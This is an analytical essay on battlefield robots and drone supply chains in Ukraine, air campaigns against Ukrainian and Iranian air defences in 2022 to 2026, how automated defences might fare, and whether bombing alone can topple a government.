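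Running a war involves much more than choosing single targets, and no robot in Ukraine decides which village to defend or when to give one up. Officers in the 3rd Army Corps told Bidochko's sources that robots and a shared live picture of the battlefield let junior officers coordinate units directly, without waiting for approval from above. People still make the decisions there, but at lower ranks than before.

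### The people behind the machines

Remotely controlled ground robots keep their operators out of danger but still need drivers. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) concludes that ground robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. According to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, commander of the 3rd Army Corps, argues that units that use robots actively could need up to 30% fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80% fewer. The two claims are compatible, since a brigade can cut its infantry and add drivers and mechanics.

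In some sectors of Ukraine's front, no more than 12 fighters hold five to ten kilometers, or about one person every 400 to 800 meters, according to *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026). Ukraine thinned its line largely because it had run short of soldiers, so the low numbers are only partly evidence of what its machines can do. Livingstone reports frontline units at 50 to 60% of their authorized strength and an overall shortfall of about 300,000 people.

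A robot delivery takes a lot of human labor. People load the robot, strap down the cargo and plan the route, and an operator drives for hours. The Lowy Institute cites a unit that ran one Termit robot on 18 trips in a month for a total of 88.5 hours, or nearly five hours of driving per trip. Mechanics then replace tracks, batteries and antennas. If the robot gets stuck close enough to reach, soldiers go and push it.

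Engineers also have to keep changing the designs, often every few weeks. In the spring, for example, light mid-range drones helped Ukraine wreck Russian supply lines. A Ukrainian officer cited by Kryzhanivska now says that drones with warheads of up to five kilograms can no longer disrupt logistics, and that first-person-view drones and mid-range drones with warheads of 20 kilograms or more do this instead. A state that automated its factories around the April design would have had a large stock of outdated drones by December.

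Ukrainian soldiers also influence what gets bought. Units spend their e-points on an online marketplace, so the products that soldiers like get more orders. The Defense Ministry also runs competitions for drones that meet its specifications. An automated state would instead need software to detect what fails in combat, determine why, and shift production. Detecting failures seems feasible now, since Delta records so much. Determining why they happened is harder when the only evidence is that a robot stopped transmitting.

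### Drone output and Chinese parts

Ukraine's government said the country's industry made about two million drones in 2024 and could make about four million a year. Most are small first-person-view drones that workers assemble by hand from delivered parts. The work requires benches, soldering irons and some training, so hundreds of companies do it, many of them in ordinary buildings.

Russia has bombed Ukrainian arms plants throughout the war without crippling this industry. The use of ground robots is rough evidence of this, because their missions quadrupled in a year in which each robot lasted for fewer of them. That could hardly have happened if the attacks had badly damaged production. A missile that destroys one workshop removes a small part of total output, and the surviving workers can start again in another basement within days or weeks.

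Both armies use many drone parts from China, but the share depends on how one counts. A drone with a frame, motors and circuit boards made in Ukraine counts as Ukrainian by most measures, even if its motors contain Chinese magnets and its battery contains Chinese cells. China makes roughly 90% of the world's strong permanent magnets and at least three quarters of its lithium-ion cells. In 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 first-person-view drones that it described as made entirely of Ukrainian components, so Chinese parts can be replaced at a small scale. Replacing them in millions of drones would require building magnet and battery plants.

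Ukraine's success with scattered workshops is therefore a poor guide to how a self-sufficient state would fare. Those workshops do the final assembly, but the stages that need big plants take place mostly in China, which Russia has no wish to bomb. A state that made everything itself would have those plants on its own soil, within reach of an attacker's missiles. If it imported the parts instead, a blockade could cut them off. It could combine the two approaches, but it could avoid both risks only by building up stocks beforehand or having a friendly neighbor.

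### What a blockade could achieve

Blockades have traditionally worked partly by making soldiers and civilians hungry. Machines don't eat, so in an automated state the people who went hungry would have no control over the war. To weaken the defense itself, a blockade would have to cause a shortage of parts.

How long that takes depends on the stockpile. Suppose an automated state uses 10,000 small drones a day and made that many a day before the blockade.

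| Share of production the blockade stops | A stock of 1 million lasts | A year's stock (3.65 million) lasts |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 days | 1 year |
| Half | 200 days | 2 years |
| A quarter | 400 days | 4 years |

A state that saw a war coming could easily afford to stockpile drones. At $350 each, a year's supply costs about $1.3 billion, or about $1.6 billion with a $100 computer in each. The main limits are age and obsolescence, because batteries lose capacity on the shelf and a design that worked in April may be useless by December. Storing magnets, cells and chips would be better, since factories can put them into whatever design is current.

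Small parts are also hard to intercept. A thousand drone cameras fit in the trunk of a car. Western sanctions haven't kept Russia from building autonomous guidance around the Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist computer sold worldwide, or around a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. A naval blockade would do very little to limit the supply of small drones in a country that shares a land border with a willing seller.

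Expensive weapons are more vulnerable to a blockade than small drones are. An air defense missile takes months to build and needs specialized parts that few companies make, and a stock of 1,000 costs about $4 billion at Patriot prices. A blockade might therefore leave the state with plenty of small drones that fly near the ground but fewer and fewer missiles that can reach a bomber. That would help a coalition that wants to strike from the air much more than one that wants to occupy the country.

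Satellite links are another outside dependency, as Russia found when it lost Starlink. Noone says Ukraine's armed robots rely on Starlink too. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, expects Ukraine to work on full autonomy for this reason and probably to achieve it at scale. An automated state would by definition have achieved it, at least for individual machines.

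### Strikes on power and factories

Even if bombing the power grid caused a national blackout, a defender could use generators to keep its drones and front-line robots charged. If each ground robot mission uses five kilowatt-hours, Ukraine's November missions would have needed an average of about 220 kilowatts, which a single large diesel generator can supply.

Smelters, battery plants and chip factories use far too much power to run on generators, and an interruption can ruin whatever is in process. Data centers have the same weakness. Strikes on the grid would therefore affect the front only once stocks ran down, while civilians would feel the effects on the first night.

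Automated factories could be easier or harder to bomb than Ukraine's workshops, depending on the kind of robot. A production line of fixed arms, each programmed for one task, is efficient but very hard to move. If the state had general-purpose robots that could carry a soldering iron down to a basement, as a human worker can, it could scatter its assembly as Ukraine does. It would still have large plants for magnets, cells and chips, and an attacker would look for those.

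### If robots make and repair robots

No army has robots that keep other robots running. If machines could recover and repair half of the wrecks, a ground robot that lasts three and a half missions would last an average of seven, and the same factories could support twice as many missions. But the repair robots would have to work within reach of the attacker's drones, where Ukraine now loses many of its machines.

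The larger effect would be on growth. An economy that needs human workers can't expand faster than it can find and train them. Robots that build both robots and robot factories remove that limit. If such an industry doubled in a year, a coalition would have to destroy between 5% and 6% of it every month just to stop it from growing. If it doubled every three months, the coalition would have to destroy about 21% a month. No bombing campaign could keep that up for long against a scattered target, so the coalition would need to find something the robots couldn't make for themselves.

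Advanced chips are the most likely bottleneck. Robots that can weld frames and wind motors still can't make their own processors without one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. The number of new robots would then depend on how many chips the state had in storage and how many it could smuggle in or salvage. Salvage matters because a robot with a broken track usually still has a working computer. If machines stripped wrecks for parts, an attacker who counted wrecks would overestimate the damage.

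## Air campaigns against national air defenses: Ukraine 2022, Iran 2025 and Iran 2026

An attacker bombing chip stores and magnet plants has to get aircraft or missiles past the air defenses around them. Three large campaigns since 2022 show how hard this is when the defenses have human crews. Russia struck most of Ukraine's air defense sites within days in 2022 but lost control of the air by about the ninth day. Israel gained air superiority over Iran within four days in June 2025. The United States and Israel suppressed Iran's defenses again from February 28, 2026, yet Iran kept shooting down drones and hitting American bases for months.

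| | Russia against Ukraine, 2022 | Israel against Iran, June 2025 | US and Israel against Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening attack | Over 100 air defense targets in 72 hours | 100 targets in 24 hours | Over 1,000 targets of all kinds in 24 hours |
| Method | Ballistic missiles, and aircraft that mostly attacked alone | Weapons hidden inside Iran, killing of commanders, mixed groups of aircraft | Jamming and mass strikes on defenses that earlier attacks had weakened |
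| Control of the air | In some places, for about nine days | From day four until the ceasefire | Almost at once at high altitude, never complete lower down |
| Attacker's aircraft losses | Several crewed aircraft in the opening weeks | No crewed aircraft | 81 US aircraft lost or damaged by October 5 |

### Why Israel succeeded where Russia failed

CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* compares Israel's 12-day campaign, Operation Rising Lion, with the first two weeks of Russia's invasion. The number of aircraft doesn't explain the results, because Russia used about 350 combat aircraft and Israel has about 240. Israeli pilots also had to fly nearly 1,000 miles to reach Tehran.

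Russia's attack seemed to work at first. Its forces fired more than 200 short-range ballistic missiles in the first week and flew about 140 sorties (flights by single aircraft) a day. They landed troops from 34 helicopters at Hostomel airport near Kyiv, and Russian planes flew up to 300 kilometers into Ukraine. Russian forces struck more than 75% of Ukraine's air defense sites in the first few days. But Ukraine saved about 90% of its mobile systems by moving them in the hours before the attack. Many Russian missiles hit sites that the launchers had just left or, in some cases, had left years earlier.

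Ukraine moved its launchers in time because the United States had warned it. While the air defense crews recovered, Ukrainian fighter pilots held off Russian pilots who had better radars and missiles. By early April, Russia had practically stopped sending aircraft into Ukrainian airspace.

Dispersal then made the surviving launchers hard to find. The Buk, a medium-range Soviet system, carries its missiles and a targeting radar on one vehicle, so a single vehicle can fight alone. Ukraine split its Buk units into small teams that appeared, fired and drove away. It added soldiers with shoulder-fired missiles to the teams, so Russian pilots who flew low to stay off the Buks' radar came within range of the soldiers. Dispersal also cut the Buk crews off from the larger radars that normally find targets for them. CSIS doubts that this would have worked as well against Israel's air force, because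 lone launchers might fail against a large formation that combines jammers, decoys and several kinds of weapon.

Russia also chose its targets too slowly. Its planners drew up a new list every 24 hours, ranked targets by when the information had arrived, and sometimes left outdated positions on the list. They seem to have assumed that every strike had worked, so they rarely struck a damaged launcher again. Israeli intelligence and air force officers started a joint target list in November 2024, watched the targets for months, and could send aircraft new locations quickly.

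The longer a strike takes to arrive, the more likely the launcher is to have moved. Suppose a launcher stays S hours in each position, and a strike arrives D hours after the attacker spots it. If the attacker is equally likely to spot it at any point during its stay, the chance that it is still there when the strike arrives is 1 − D/S, or zero if D is longer than S.

| Delay between sighting and strike | Launcher stays 12 hours | Stays 6 hours | Stays 2 hours |
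|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 hours | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 83% | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 99% | 97% | 92% |

An attacker who takes 24 hours to strike a launcher after finding it will miss every launcher that moves daily, however accurate the missiles are. Moving more often helps much less against an attacker who can strike within minutes, as drones do at the front in Ukraine. It also reduces the time the launcher can fire. If each move takes half an hour, a launcher that moves after every two hours in position is out of service for a fifth of the time.

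On June 13, 2025, Israel also killed the leaders of the Revolutionary Guard's Aerospace Force, which ran Iran's strategic air defense and long-range strikes. CSIS thinks this probably paralyzed the air defense, because Iran had centralized decisions in the commanders who were killed. Russia tried to assassinate Ukrainian political leaders and sent personal appeals to Ukrainian commanders to give up, but neither effort targeted the air defenses.

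Russia's other problems are better evidence about its air force than about air defense in general. Its ground commanders diverted aircraft to support their own troops before the air force had finished its work. Russian jamming disrupted Russian radios so badly that the army scaled back the jamming, and Russian air defense crews repeatedly shot down Russian aircraft. Russian pilots flew fewer than 100 training hours a year, while Israeli pilots probably flew 180 or more.

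Iran was also a much easier opponent than Ukraine. Ukraine had upgraded its air defenses after Russia's first attack in 2014, while Israel had been destroying Iran's best equipment for more than a year. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts*, Israel hit the radar of an S-300 battery, Iran's most capable Russian system, in April 2024 and attacked more air defenses that October. Most S-300 sites were empty afterward. Footage from a command center near the Natanz nuclear facility also suggested that the early warning radars and missile batteries ran on separate systems. Passing data between them would have used up some of the short time available to respond to stealth aircraft.

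With only two campaigns and so many differences between them, nobody can say how much each cause contributed to the outcomes. Dispersal clearly protected Ukraine's launchers, but a faster attacker might still have found many of them. Iran's defenses might have collapsed even if its commanders had survived.

### Attacks from inside the country

Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, smuggled drones and missiles to hidden bases in Iran, then launched them at air defenses from close by. CSIS considers this the only really new part of Israel's method. A long-range battery can engage an approaching aircraft but cannot stop a swarm of small drones that takes off nearby.

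Ukraine had carried out a similar attack 12 days earlier, on June 1, 2025. In Operation Spider's Web, it launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometers from Ukraine. Ukraine said the drones hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated that they hit about 20 and destroyed about half of those. The targets were bombers and other aircraft on the ground, so the attack didn't open the way for an air campaign as Israel's did. But it shows that Iran's security services weren't the only ones that failed to stop this kind of attack.

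Such attacks take months or years to prepare and use up the network that carries them out. An attacker would therefore want to save one for the first hours of a campaign, when blinding a few radars helps all the aircraft that follow. CSIS recommends defending each site against small drones, because counterintelligence won't catch every plot and AI will reduce the number of people a plot needs.

### Iran's air defense in 2026

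Iran started the 2026 war with about 100 air defense launchers, according to *Why has Iran's air defence network failed so badly?* (Hill, 2026). American and Israeli aircraft jammed and bombed these defenses from the first hours, and the two countries struck more than 2,000 targets in the first four days. Callum Kaye, an analyst interviewed by Hill, thinks the remaining S-300 batteries used weaker Iranian-made radars. Their crews would have had to turn up the power to see far enough, making the radars easy targets for missiles that home in on radar signals. Kaye spoke on the war's fourth day, when outsiders knew little about individual batteries.

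After losing most of its large air defense systems, Iran practiced air denial, which means hindering an opponent's air operations without trying to control the air. Air University's *Suppression of Enemy Air Defense (SEAD) in Iran’s Defense Doctrine* describes this as the aim of Iran's doctrine. In 2026 Iran left the high altitudes to American and Israeli aircraft and used cheap drones and missiles to make low-level flight, nearby bases and ships unsafe.

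Analysts disagree about how to describe the result. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* credits the United States with air supremacy, a stronger form of control than air superiority. Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026) says that the United States controlled the air above 20,000 feet over large parts of Iran but lost the contest below that altitude. The MIT Security Studies Program's *What the Iran War Reveals about American Airpower* says that the contested layer usually extends up to about 15,000 feet.

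The two descriptions are more compatible than they seem. Task & Purpose's *What the Iran war is teaching the US about air superiority* notes that the US Air Force defines air superiority for a particular operation "at a given time and place". American bombers could attack targets across Iran without prohibitive interference, but aircraft that had to stay low and close to the coast, such as those protecting ships in the Strait of Hormuz, could not operate as freely. Zagorodnyuk's idea of band-limited control fits this pattern well.

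Low altitudes were already dangerous in the 1991 Gulf War, when two-thirds of the US Air Force aircraft lost to Iraqi fire were shot down below 12,000 feet. Iran's drones extended this danger to ships and to bases hundreds of kilometers away.

Control of the high altitudes would be enough for an intervention that only bombed particular radars or factories, but an occupation would need helicopters and transport planes that fly low and land. The rescue of the two-man F-15E crew in April gives some idea of the risk. US forces had to destroy two of their own MC-130J transport planes in Iran, and a rescue helicopter was damaged. The rescuers still brought both men home, so low-level flight over Iran was possible despite these losses.

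### American aircraft losses

The Congressional Research Service report *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5, lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged in the war. Of these, 49 were drones, including 45 MQ-9 Reapers, and the other 32 were crewed.

| Cause | Crewed aircraft | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian fire in flight | 5 | An F-15E, an A-10 and an Apache helicopter lost; an F-35A and probably a rescue helicopter damaged |
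| Iranian strikes on parked aircraft | 15 | Eight F-15s, five KC-135 tankers, an A-10 and an E-3 radar plane |
| Friendly fire | 3 | F-15Es over Kuwait |
| Destroyed by US forces | 6 | Two MC-130J transports and four AH-6 helicopters during rescue operations |
| Crashes and other incidents | 3 | Two KC-135s, one of which crashed, and an MH-60 helicopter |

Iran shot down three crewed aircraft in more than seven months, the same number that friendly fire destroyed on March 2 alone. beSpacific's *Report Details Loss or Damage of 42 U.S. Aircraft* lists more than 13,000 American sorties in the first 39 days. Iran shot down two crewed aircraft in that period, or about one for every 6,500 sorties. In Vietnam, by comparison, the United States lost 382 of the 833 F-105 fighters built.

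Published totals differ mainly because they come from different months. In March, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower, Attrition, and Air Superiority* reported that enemy fire had brought down no crewed aircraft. That was true until early April, when Iran shot down the F-15E and the A-10. A May report by the Congressional Research Service counted 42 aircraft lost or damaged. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) notes that the researchers had no access to classified damage assessments, and The Aviationist's *Congressional Report on Operation Epic Fury Lists 42 U.S. Aircraft Damaged* (2026) found notable omissions in the report.

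Of the 39 aircraft added between May and October, 24 are drones. Another nine are jets that Iran hit in a September strike on a base in Jordan; eight had light damage and returned to service. Scanlon (2026) explains in *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles* that the new list also includes helicopter losses that the Pentagon's inspector general disclosed in September. Four were the AH-6s, which US forces probably destroyed during the April rescue, before the earlier count came out.

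Iran shot down one more crewed aircraft after April, an Apache that a drone brought down in June, so the near doubling of the total does not show that Iran became much better at shooting them down. The Washington Examiner's *Air Force’s ‘NASCAR pit crews’ forced into overdrive by Iran war* (2026) reports that rescuers saved both of the Apache's pilots.

Iran was much more successful against drones. The count of lost Reapers rose from 24 in May to at least 45 in August, and US officials said Iran had downed at least two MQ-1 drones in September. Task & Purpose says Iran shot down all 45 Reapers, while the Congressional Research Service says only that the US military lost them, which could include accidents. Reapers are slow and circle for hours over the area they are watching. But they can fly well above 20,000 feet, so either some Iranian weapons still reached higher than usually described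 or the Reapers were flying low.

Asia Times suggests that many mobile, hidden air defense systems survived the bombing. It also mentions a Russian contract to supply Iran with 500 shoulder-fired missile launchers, but deliveries don't start until 2027, so those launchers can't account for the losses in 2026.

Uncrewed aircraft also spare a human-led attacker casualties and rescue missions. The United States lost 45 Reapers with no crew aboard to be killed or rescued, while the loss of one F-15E led to a rescue mission in which it lost additional aircraft.

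### Tankers, radars and bases

Iran did more damage to American air operations on the ground than in the air. *Iran's Asymmetric Counterair Campaign* (Bremer and Grieco, 2026) argues that Iran deliberately attacked the things that combat aircraft depend on. In March it damaged five KC-135 tankers at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. Two weeks later, at the same base, it hit an E-3, an aircraft that carries a large radar and a crew that directs other aircraft. Bremer and Grieco describe the E-3 as destroyed, but it appears on the congressional list as damaged by a direct hit.

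The United States had only 16 E-3s, and fewer than 60% of them were fit to fly before the war. It had sent six to the region, barely enough to keep two in the air at all times. Losing one could leave periods when nobody had a complete picture of the airspace.

Iranian drones destroyed two satellite communications terminals at the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain. Other attacks damaged or destroyed radars in Qatar and Jordan that detect ballistic missiles and direct interceptors at them. This damage shortens the warning time for the next attack, so more missiles get through. Ukraine's strikes on Russian radars and jammers had a similar effect.

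US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, told the Defense Department's inspector general that Iranian strikes "damaged and destroyed hundreds of buildings and structures" at bases in eight countries (Peck, *Iranian strikes damaged hundreds of US military buildings, dozens of aircraft*, 2026). *Operation Epic Fury* (Department of Defense Inspector General, 2026) reports seven Americans killed in action and 417 wounded through June, out of more than 50,000 service members deployed. Those casualties are low for attacks on this scale, so the strikes hurt American forces mainly by destroying equipment and making them operate from farther away.

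The threat pushed carriers, stealth fighters and tankers back to Israel, Jordan and the Arabian Sea. Aircraft could still reach targets across Iran from there. But a tanker that starts farther away burns more of its own fuel on the way and has less left for the fighters, so they fly fewer sorties and spend less time over their targets. Iran achieved this without destroying the tanker fleet, by making closer bases too dangerous to use.

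Better parking would have prevented some of the damage. Mark Cancian, a senior adviser at CSIS, told Task & Purpose that the aircraft Iran hit were parked in the open, wingtip to wingtip, in spots American forces had used for decades. In war games of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, Cancian found that 90% of US aircraft losses happened on the ground. The January 2023 report on those games attributes this to China's large missile arsenal and the small number of bases within reach of Taiwan.

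Iran's record supports the concern but not the exact share. Of the 20 crewed American aircraft that Iranian fire hit, 15 (75%) were on the ground, but most of those could fly again. Of the 20, Iran destroyed three in the air and at most one, the E-3, on the ground. China has far more missiles than Iran, so its attacks could destroy a larger share of the aircraft they hit.

Hardened shelters can protect aircraft from missiles that get through air defenses. In October 2024, 32 Iranian ballistic missiles got through to Israel's Nevatim air base, and one hit a hardened shelter for an F-35. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the attack didn't damage any aircraft. A coalition could build shelters, keep spare runways and spread its aircraft over many airfields, but this takes years and needs the hosts' consent. Some Gulf states had refused to let the United States attack Iran from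 their bases even before the war. Commercial satellite images also make it easier for an opponent to find the new airfields.

### Interceptors

Bases that can't move depend on interceptors, and these run out quickly. In June 2025, Iran fired about 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, of which 50 to 60 are known to have got through. To help stop the rest, the United States used more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 ship-launched SM-3s. The Foreign Policy Research Institute estimates that this was about a quarter of the American stock of each, and puts the total cost of the defense, including Israel's interceptors, at $2.7 billion to $4.7 billion. The United States planned to buy only 37 THAAD interceptors in the following fiscal year, and at that rate it would take about four years to replace 150.

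If Iran had fired 2,000 missiles and the United States had used THAAD interceptors at the same rate, the United States would have needed about 600, nearly all of the roughly 650 it had bought since 2010. A larger attack could have had this effect even if the missiles were no more accurate.

Israel's control of the air saved many interceptors. Israeli aircraft bombed mobile launchers and sealed the entrances of the tunnels where Iran kept them, so Iran never fired as many missiles at once as it had in October 2024. An intervening coalition would likewise have to destroy the defender's launchers before it ran out of interceptors.

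The 2026 war used even more weapons. The inspector general reported $22.3 billion in expended munitions by June 29, including bombs and attack missiles as well as interceptors. Fortune's *The Pentagon admits that Iranian strikes damaged and destroyed hundreds of buildings* (2026) says experts expect contractors to need about three years to restore prewar stocks. A coalition that fought one such war might not be ready for another until its stocks were restored.

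Defenders also run out of interceptors, which helps an attacker who hasn't won control of the air. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* finds that Ukraine often stops more than 85% of Russia's long-range attack drones but has intercepted only about 10% of its ballistic missiles in 2026, so about 150 of the 167 counted that year got through. Russia can therefore hit power stations even though Ukraine still keeps Russian aircraft out of its airspace. A coalition with enough ballistic missiles could likewise strike an automated state's fixed targets without first winning air superiority, although missiles cost far more per target than bombs.

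### Inference: what automation would change

Nobody has attacked an automated air defense, so any account of how one would have fared in these campaigns is inference. But the campaigns show which of the defenses' weaknesses came from people and which came from physics or design.

Killing commanders would probably achieve little against a fully automated defense. Software on each launcher could hold standing orders and react to an attack within seconds, even without contact with any headquarters. Ukraine's Buk crews came close to doing this, but they needed training and initiative. Just Security argues that killing human leaders works best when a few individuals hold authority. If a ruler insisted on approving every launch, the automated defense would again be vulnerable to the killing of its leaders.

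Launchers that fire without orders also need a reliable way to recognize friendly aircraft. The United States lost three F-15Es to friendly fire over Kuwait even with people involved. A state with no crewed aircraft could accept more such mistakes, but its launchers would still be shooting at its own drones. An attacker that learned to imitate the drones' identification signal might fly past the launchers unharmed.

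Automated launchers could also fight when human crews hold back. Iran fired almost no surface-to-air missiles in the June 2025 war, and one Israeli navigator claims that it fired none. The cause could have been broken communications, or crews' fear that they would die if they switched on their radars. With automated launchers, which have no such fear, Iran might have shot down Israeli aircraft on the first night, but it would also have exposed more of its launchers.

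Automation wouldn't hide a radar's signal. Ukrainian crews protected themselves by switching their radars on and off, and software could coordinate this better, with one radar transmitting briefly while launchers elsewhere fired. But that requires data links, which an attacker can jam, or locate if the links use radio. Launchers cut off from the network would have to use their own radars, as the Buks did, and each would see only a small part of the sky. Cameras and microphones emit no signals, but they have shorter ranges and work worse in bad weather.

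Automation would make it easier to move the launchers, since machines can pack up every few hours without sleep. The launchers would still need roads, fuel and places to hide, and if a program chose their positions by fixed rules, an attacker with months of satellite images might learn those rules. Underground storage would have the same flaw as Iran's missile tunnels, because the attacker can bomb the entrances that the launchers have to come out through, even if they can wait inside for years.

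Israel began training against the S-300 in 2007 and later studied an earlier version that Greece owned, so it knew a great deal about the systems it would face in Iran. A coalition that captured one automated launcher and copied its software could practice against the copy thousands of times in simulation. If the country's other launchers ran the same software, a jamming pattern or decoy that worked against the copy might work against all of them until the defender noticed and sent out an update. The defender could reduce this risk by running several different programs, but this would make maintenance and testing more complicated.

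Deception would also be harder to correct after communications failed. A human crew that sees 40 identical aircraft flying in a perfectly straight line may suspect a trick without being warned. An isolated automated launcher has only its training and last instructions, and it might fire all its missiles at decoys.

Infiltration would remain a threat. A state with no soldiers at its air defense sites has fewer people for a foreign service to bribe or threaten, but also fewer to notice a strange truck. A coalition could still smuggle in drones through ordinary trade, as long as the country imports anything. The state's best protection would probably be cheap guard drones at every radar and launcher, which a country that mass-produces drones could easily afford. The attacker would then need more drones in each hidden store, which would make the stores easier to find.

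The greatest danger to a coalition might be attacks on its bases outside the defended country. Iran kept striking American bases despite heavy bombing and the death of its supreme leader on the war's first night. A state with automated factories and launchers could send far more drones. Bremer and Grieco recommend that the US Air Force automate its support aircraft, because uncrewed planes are cheaper to replace and need less from a base. A coalition that did so could lose tankers without losing crews, as happened with Reapers in 2026.

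## Whether bombing without occupation removes a government

In 2026 the United States and Israel had enough control of the air to bomb fixed targets across Iran for weeks. They sent no army to take Tehran, so the war is a fairly direct test of whether bombing alone can remove a government. Nine months after the first strikes, the Islamic Republic was still in power.

### The 2026 war against Iran

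Regime change was one of several aims the United States and Israel declared for their strikes on Iran. On February 28, the day the strikes began, President Donald Trump told Iranians, "When we are finished, take over your government." Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the bombing would create the conditions for Iranians to do so. The two governments also wanted to destroy Iran's missiles and keep it from building a nuclear weapon. In June Trump claimed he had never cared about regime change, but in September he again called on Iranians to rise up.

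David Barnea, the head of Mossad, had a plan for using the bombing to replace Iran's government. After several days of strikes and assassinations, the opposition would riot and the state would collapse. The director of the CIA called the idea farcical before the war. By March 20 Netanyahu was saying that "you can't do revolutions from the air" and that there had to be a ground component. Trump admitted to secretly arming Iranian Kurdish groups before the war, but American officials dropped the idea of arming them for an offensive into Iran.

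The bombing did enormous damage before a ceasefire on April 8. *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched* (Al-Shalchi, 2026) reports that it wiped out Iran's small air force and nearly all of its navy except speedboats. On the first day it killed dozens of top leaders, including Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, who had ruled for more than three decades. The World Health Organization counted 3,375 Iranians killed and more than 33,000 injured. The Jerusalem Post's *Between Israel and US elections* cites Pentagon estimates that the attackers destroyed up to 90% of the industry that makes Iran's drones, ballistic missiles and naval equipment.

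After a strike killed Khamenei, Iran took about a week to replace him with his son Mojtaba. Mojtaba had still not appeared in public by July, according to *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026). Israeli officials believe the same strike badly wounded him. In *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (Perry, 2026), former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures say the Revolutionary Guards may now dominate the key decisions. The killings may therefore have moved power toward the military. Trump noted that they had also removed several people Washington had considered as possible successors.

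Iran had prepared to lose its leaders. Its "mosaic defense" lets local commanders fight on without a headquarters, and *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) traces it to a doctrine that the Revolutionary Guards formalized in 2005.

Iran then put economic pressure on its attackers. It largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil and gas passes, and fired thousands of missiles and drones at Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Brent crude, the main international oil benchmark, rose 74%, from $72.48 a barrel just before the war to a peak of $126.41 on April 30. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for the Republicans' defeat in the November midterm elections.

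Neither side has found a way to end this standoff. The United States answered the closure with a blockade of Iranian ports. Both sides eased off after signing an interim deal in June, but Naharnet's *Hormuz future unsettled even as more ships venture through* (2026) reported that traffic was still far below its prewar level. Fighting resumed in July. In December Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, insisted that the strait would stay closed until the United States met Tehran's demands (Israel National News' *Iran challenges Trump over Hormuz, refuses to back down on seven demands* (2026)). Two days later the foreign minister offered to reopen it swiftly on the same condition, in an interview that Iranian state television carried (Press TV's *Araghchi* (2026)).

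The uprising in Barnea's plan never happened, though the war was a poor test of whether one could have succeeded. Iranian security forces had killed thousands of protesters in the weeks before the war. Trump told people to take shelter during the strikes, and Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, told supporters to stay home and wait for a "final call". Government supporters held rallies every night during the war.

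### Whether Iran won

Shuker and Milburn argue that Iran prevailed because it survived, used the strait to raise the cost of the war, and negotiated from a stronger position than before. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, which had taken most of the fire, sent delegations to Khamenei's funeral.

James Jeffrey, a former US ambassador, disagrees in the Washington Institute's *Iran Didn’t Win the War*. He accepts that the attackers failed to overthrow the regime, but he judges the result over the whole regional conflict since October 2023, which left Iran much weaker. Mina (2026) argues in *Survival Is Not Strength* that institutions can survive while a government loses public trust and relies increasingly on coercion. Mina was replying to the scholars Narges Bajoghli and Vali Nasr, who think the war has produced a new and more confident Iran.

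Jeffrey and Mina wrote in June, before the fighting resumed, and later evidence partly supports both readings. Inflation passed 80%, and the International Monetary Fund expected the economy to shrink by 5.4% this year. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute told Al-Shalchi that the government was still firmly in control but that senior figures, including Rezaei, were quietly backing talks because they feared an open-ended war. In November Iran unveiled a new underground missile base, and the BBC found construction at two major missile sites and 12 other bases.

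The two readings agree that bombing did not remove the government. Arab News' *How long can Iran's regime fight on?* (2026) reports that on the first day, bettors on the prediction site Polymarket gave the regime a 55% chance of collapsing by the end of 2027. By June they gave it 13%. The government could still fall, and if it does, the bombing may have contributed.

### Punishment and denial

Iran's survival would not have surprised the political scientist Robert Pape. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), Pape studied more than 30 air campaigns between 1917 and 1991 and described a government's decision to hold out with a simple equation:

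value of resisting = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

A government gives in when B × p(B) is less than C × p(C). B is the value of what it keeps if it holds out successfully, and p(B) is its chance of doing so. C is the value of what it would lose by holding out, and p(C) is the chance of that loss.

Bombing cities or power plants to make people suffer, which Pape calls punishment, raises C, the damage a government suffers by resisting. Denial lowers p(B), the chance that resistance succeeds, by wrecking the military plan the government relies on. Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 100, has an 80% chance of staying in power by resisting, and is certain to suffer damage worth 20. Resisting is then worth 60 (80 minus 20). Doubling the damage lowers that to 40, while cutting the chance of success to 20% instead lowers it to zero.

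Pape found that punishment rarely works, because modern states can bear a great deal of suffering and bombing tends to turn people's anger on the attacker. Denial has a better record. In Pape's account, Japan surrendered in 1945 because its leaders no longer thought they could defeat an invasion, and the destruction of its cities mattered much less. American bombing failed against North Vietnam while the communists were fighting a guerrilla war that needed few supplies, but it had some success in 1972, when they were attacking with tanks. Pape thought decapitation, meaning attacks on leaders and their communications, was unreliable because leaders are hard to find and their successors may be no more willing to yield.

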